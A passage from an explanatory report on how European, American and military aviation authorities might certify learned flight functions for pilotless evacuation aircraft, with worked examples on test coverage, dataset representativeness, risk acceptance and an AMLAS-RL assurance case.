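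2. *Dependencies.* In dry air, pressure and temperature determine density, so density needs no levels of its own. The lift group shrinks to 1,000 combinations. Dust also depends on the surface and wind, but only with some probability, so it stays in.
3. *Physical limits.* Suppose four of the ten surfaces, such as wet grass, raise no dust. They need only the zero-dust level, so surface and dust have 64 possible combinations instead of 100. The approach group falls to 6,400.
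4. *Criticality.* The developers replace ten equal bands of height with six unequal ones, narrow near the ground and wide above it. The approach group falls to 3,840.

The total is now 4,840. Running 100 simulated landings for each combination would take 484,000 landings, which is feasible.

The grouping accounts for most of the reduction and is also the easiest step to get wrong. A heavy aircraft takes longer to stop its descent, and dust delays the software's detection of the ground. Either may be harmless alone, but together they could cause a crash. Load and dust are in different groups here, so the developers could report complete coverage without testing them together. They need evidence that the groups don't interact, for instance from random tests across both. Coverage also applies only to the listed conditions. Developers could derive that list from recorded operations, the subject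 of *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), but it would then miss any hazard that no recorded flight encountered.

EASA wants datasets to be both complete and representative, requirements that *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes as coupled. A complete dataset has examples of every relevant combination, while a representative one has them in the proportions that occur in service. One dataset can rarely meet both requirements well. If developers test all 4,840 combinations equally often, they oversample rare conditions and cannot read the average failure rate directly from the results. They can weight the results by real frequencies, if they know them, or keep two test sets, one for each requirement.

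The same paper criticises an earlier check of representativeness for relying on one simple feature and one significance test. The result of such a test depends heavily on the amount of data. If 20 per cent of real landings are dusty, a set of 40 test landings with only four dusty ones, half the real share, would pass at the usual 5 per cent threshold. A set of 100,000 with 19.5 per cent dusty landings would fail, although the difference hardly matters. Developers should therefore report the size of the mismatch as well as the test result.

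### Europe's proposals

EASA is writing general guidance before it approves many products. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will at first accept only systems whose learned parts are below levels A and B and were trained by supervised learning, which uses examples with known correct answers. Training must finish before the system enters service.

EASA also classifies systems by how much they do without people. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes level 1 systems as assisting people and level 2 systems as acting under human oversight. Level 3 systems may operate with little or no real-time human intervention. A pilotless evacuation aircraft that uses learned functions to make its own flight decisions would be level 3.

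On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal prepares the industry for AI levels 1 and 2. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) mentions supervised and unsupervised learning among the techniques covered. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each branch of aviation.

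EASA addresses reinforcement learning and level 3 in a separate document, Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, published on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) says the document covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent, and invited comments until 12 August. A concept paper is non-binding guidance about possible future rules.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters, describes three of the paper's ideas that matter for evacuation. The first is *delegated oversight*, in which an independent system takes over monitoring from a human. Like run-time assurance, it is weak on perception, because a simple monitoring system cannot detect whether the camera has missed a person.

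Credit for service experience is the second idea. Developers could gather evidence by running a system in shadow operation.

The third is *net safety benefit*. Certification normally considers only the harm a system could do when it fails. Under the proposal, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. According to the essay, the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a minimum level, and an EASA board would decide each case. A learned landing controller that could crash the aircraft would therefore not qualify, while a learned route adviser might drop from level C to level D. The essay does not specify whether only a reduction in accidents would count as a safety benefit, or also saving a patient whom no other aircraft could reach. EASA's paper of September 2026 states that AI cannot lower safety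 expectations, so the board will probably interpret the idea narrowly.

The same paper lists questions for regulators to ask applicants. A developer of evacuation aircraft would find several hard to answer, such as whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases and whether the expected human role is realistic in an emergency. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

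The systems closest to approval perform narrower tasks than flying an aircraft. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists practical uses that include spotting traffic or runways by camera and, for drones, finding obstacles on a delivery pad, but the list includes no learned flight controller. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first approvals to be for software that warns pilots of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection.

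### The joint standard and what it leaves out

EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American counterpart SAE International are writing a common standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, the first issue covers only supervised models that do not change in service, up to level C. Developers cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment gives a higher level. It does not cover cybersecurity or human factors.

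The table applies those limits to functions an evacuation aircraft might have. The levels are plausible assignments, not official ones.

| Learned function | Training | Plausible level | Covered by first issue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a cruising height to a remote pilot | supervised | D | yes |
| Finds obstacles, with a separate monitor that can stop the descent | supervised | C | probably |
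| Is the only means of detecting people below | supervised | A or B | no |
| Flies the aircraft, trained to imitate pilots | supervised | A | no |
| Flies the aircraft, with a verified backup | reinforcement learning | C | no |
| Adjusts its own weights in flight | any | any | no |

The second and fifth rows depend on a monitor or backup lowering the level required of the learned part. Current guidelines for aircraft systems allow this in principle. If a catastrophe would require two independent parts to fail, developers can build one to level A and the other to a level as low as C. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA gives no reduction merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. Developers would have to show that the backup is independent, for example that it doesn't rely on the same camera. Even then, the standard would not cover a controller trained by reinforcement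 learning.

SAE received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot on the standard and was aiming to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A report on what reinforcement learning would require beyond the current text is targeted for June 2027. That report will come before any rules, so developers who train flight controllers this way are unlikely to have a common standard soon.

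### The American approach

The FAA is working project by project rather than writing general rules first. Its roadmap separates *learned* AI, which stays fixed in service, from *learning* AI, which continues to change. Developers can seek approval for one version of a learned system, and each update needs its own safety evidence. Learning AI has no fixed version to approve, so the evidence would have to cover the learning process. The FAA treats this as a research topic that may require new regulations and repeated certification.

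It wants experience to start where failures do the least harm. Its roadmap suggests that level D may be enough for small uncrewed aircraft, even for systems that could lead to loss of control. That reasoning depends on nobody being aboard, so developers of a drone that carries a patient could not rely on it.

Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, took one of the first systems through this process. The system used a small neural network to suggest efficient cruising altitudes to pilots, and it was at level D because pilots could ignore the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The two then agreed in writing on what evidence would show compliance. The agreement shows that a neural network can fit within existing American rules, but the evidence requirements for level D are far less demanding than those for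 flight control.

The FAA has also told industry which properties of a trained model it wants measured. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, these include the size of the model's errors, the statistical confidence in its output, how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs. The FAA worries that the joint standard focuses on how developers work and too little on the finished model. The concern is reasonable because a team can follow every step and still produce a detector that misses people in dust.

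The research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, posted in June 2026, covers work from 2021 to 2024 on verification methods and run-time assurance. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, which suggests that existing ones will not be enough for the most critical functions.

One candidate is the *Overarching Properties*, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative for software that current standards cannot handle. Developers argue that a product has three properties:

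- *Intent*: the specified behaviour is what people actually need.
- *Correctness*: the product behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions.
- *Innocuity*: anything in the product beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm.

Innocuity is especially hard to show for a neural network, because engineers cannot point to the weights that are surplus to the specification.

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on a hypothetical level A system. The FAA sponsored the study, but the study is not FAA policy. After touchdown, three cameras photograph the runway. Each camera has its own filter, which blocks unusual images, and its own neural network, which estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A flight management system combines the three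 estimates and steers the aircraft.

The images came from a simulated Cessna Grand Caravan, the type Merlin plans to use, at a single airport. The table gives the combined squared error in position and heading for three versions of the network:

| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
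| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The version trained on all the data has an average error of about 6.3, which represents neither its daytime nor its nighttime error. A regulator who saw only the average could approve night landings based on daytime results.

The hazard assessment treats both wrong steering and loss of steering as catastrophic, which limits what the filter can achieve. Blocking an unfamiliar image prevents a wrong estimate but leaves that camera with none. Three cameras protect against one broken lens, but darkness affects all of them at once. If all three use the same network, they may all give poor estimates, or their filters may block all three images. An evacuation aircraft with three cameras and one detector would have the same problem in dust.

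### Military approval and who accepts the risk

In the United States, each armed service has its own airworthiness authority. The authority's engineers compare a design with criteria from a Pentagon handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, which each programme tailors to its aircraft. If the design does not meet a criterion, the engineers assess the risk. The authority can still allow flights, usually with restrictions, once a sufficiently senior official has accepted that risk.

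The rank depends on a matrix in the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, and on the department's acquisition rules. For a hazard that could kill someone, the standard version works as follows:

| Probability over one aircraft's life | Risk | Who can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or higher | high | the service's acquisition executive |
| from 1 in a million up to 1 in 1,000 | serious | the programme executive officer |
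| below 1 in a million | medium | the programme manager |

A representative of the people who will use the aircraft must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

If an evacuation aircraft makes 3,000 flights in its life and the learned controller causes one crash in 100,000 flights, the chance of such a crash over the aircraft's life is about 3 per cent, which is rated a high risk. The rating would fall to serious only if the controller caused fewer than one crash in 3 million flights, and no flight programme could demonstrate that. Unless a service approves different thresholds, one of its most senior acquisition officials will therefore have to decide whether the aircraft may carry patients.

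The standard also grades software by how much control it has. For software that can cause a death with no one able to intervene, developers must analyse the requirements, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If they leave this work unspecified or incomplete, they must record a high risk and refer it to the programme manager for a decision. Analysing a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour, so developers may well be unable to complete the work. A civil applicant cannot get approval without an agreed way to show compliance, whereas a military programme can record the missing evidence as a risk and ask someone to accept it. This could put a useful aircraft into service years earlier, but it also lets an official accept a risk that nobody has been able to measure.

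Under the rules of Britain's Military Aviation Authority, named officers called duty holders are personally accountable for risk to life in the aircraft they operate. They must keep that risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

Neither system determines whether a particular mission should launch. The American matrix covers the harm an aircraft could cause but not the harm to a patient who is not evacuated, so a commander still has to weigh the two for each flight.

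### An assurance case for reinforcement learning

Officials can judge a risk better if they know which evidence supports each part of the safety claim. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, organises this evidence for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

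Their example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and should spend little time in eight unsafe zones. All positions are random. Three sets of 16 range sensors measure the distance to the goal, the zones and the obstacle, and a policy sets the speed of each wheel. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. AMLAS-RL has six stages:

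1. *Scope.* Developers describe the vehicle and its surroundings, study the hazards and set safety requirements.
2. *Requirements for the policy.* They translate these into requirements that the learned part must meet. Here the policy controls the whole vehicle, so the requirements carry over unchanged.
3. *Data.* For supervised learning, this stage produces datasets. A reinforcement learning policy generates its own data by acting, so developers write plans for training and internal testing instead, and an independent team writes a verification plan.
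4. *Learning.* Developers design the reward, train the policy and record the internal test results.
5. *Verification.* The results show whether the policy meets its requirements. If it does not, the developers return to an earlier stage.
6. *Deployment.* They test the policy within the whole system and log erroneous behaviour.

Each stage also produces part of the written safety argument. In the third stage, Imrie and colleagues apply four tests of data quality to the simulator. Its inputs should resemble those in service (relevance), its physics should be right (accuracy), it should cover the operating conditions (completeness), and training should revisit situations often enough (balance).

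The vehicle's requirements show how easily errors enter at the start. The hazard study found substantial risk to the cargo after a total of about 20 time steps in unsafe zones during the mission. The requirement forbids more than 20 steps in an unsafe zone but omits that separate visits count together. A vehicle that made five visits of 15 steps each would spend 75 steps in unsafe zones, yet could pass a test that applied the requirement literally. Another requirement presumably limits the risk of hitting the obstacle to 10 per cent, but it is worded so loosely that a verification team could read 0.1 as the probability of avoiding the obstacle.

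The choice of training method can also weaken a requirement. One option that Imrie and colleagues discuss is a *constrained Markov decision process*, which finds the policy π that solves

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

If the constraint limits the average number of steps in unsafe zones to d = 20, a policy that spends 10 steps there on each of nine missions and 110 on the tenth satisfies it, even though the tenth mission damages the cargo. Similarly, an evacuation controller that keeps acceleration low on average could still kill a patient on one flight.

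The method could support a claim about an evacuation landing. In an invented case, the developers claim that at surveyed sites in daylight, the aircraft will descend onto a person on at most one landing in 1,000. For a descent onto someone to happen, at least one of four things must go wrong:

- The detector misses the person or reports them too late.
- The controller commands a descent although the detector has reported someone.
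- The aircraft cannot stop in time.
- Conditions leave the declared domain without the monitor noticing.

The chance of failure is therefore at most the sum of the four probabilities:

P(descent onto a person) ≤ p_detector + p_controller + p_stopping + p_domain

A formal proof could reduce the second term to zero if its assumptions hold. Suppose other evidence limits the third term to 0.01 per cent and the fourth to 0.02 per cent. The detector missed nobody in the developers' 200 independent recorded landings with people nearby, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 per cent. The total is then 1.53 per cent, or about one landing in 65.

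The detector is the weakest part of the system, and perfecting everything else would lower the total by only 0.03 points. To support the original claim, the developers would need about 4,300 recorded landings in which the same version of the detector missed nothing. Crewed helicopters are the safest source of recordings, but soldiers may behave differently when they know a pilot can see them. An official who accepts the claim based on these recordings is also assuming that people will keep the same distance from an aircraft with no pilot.
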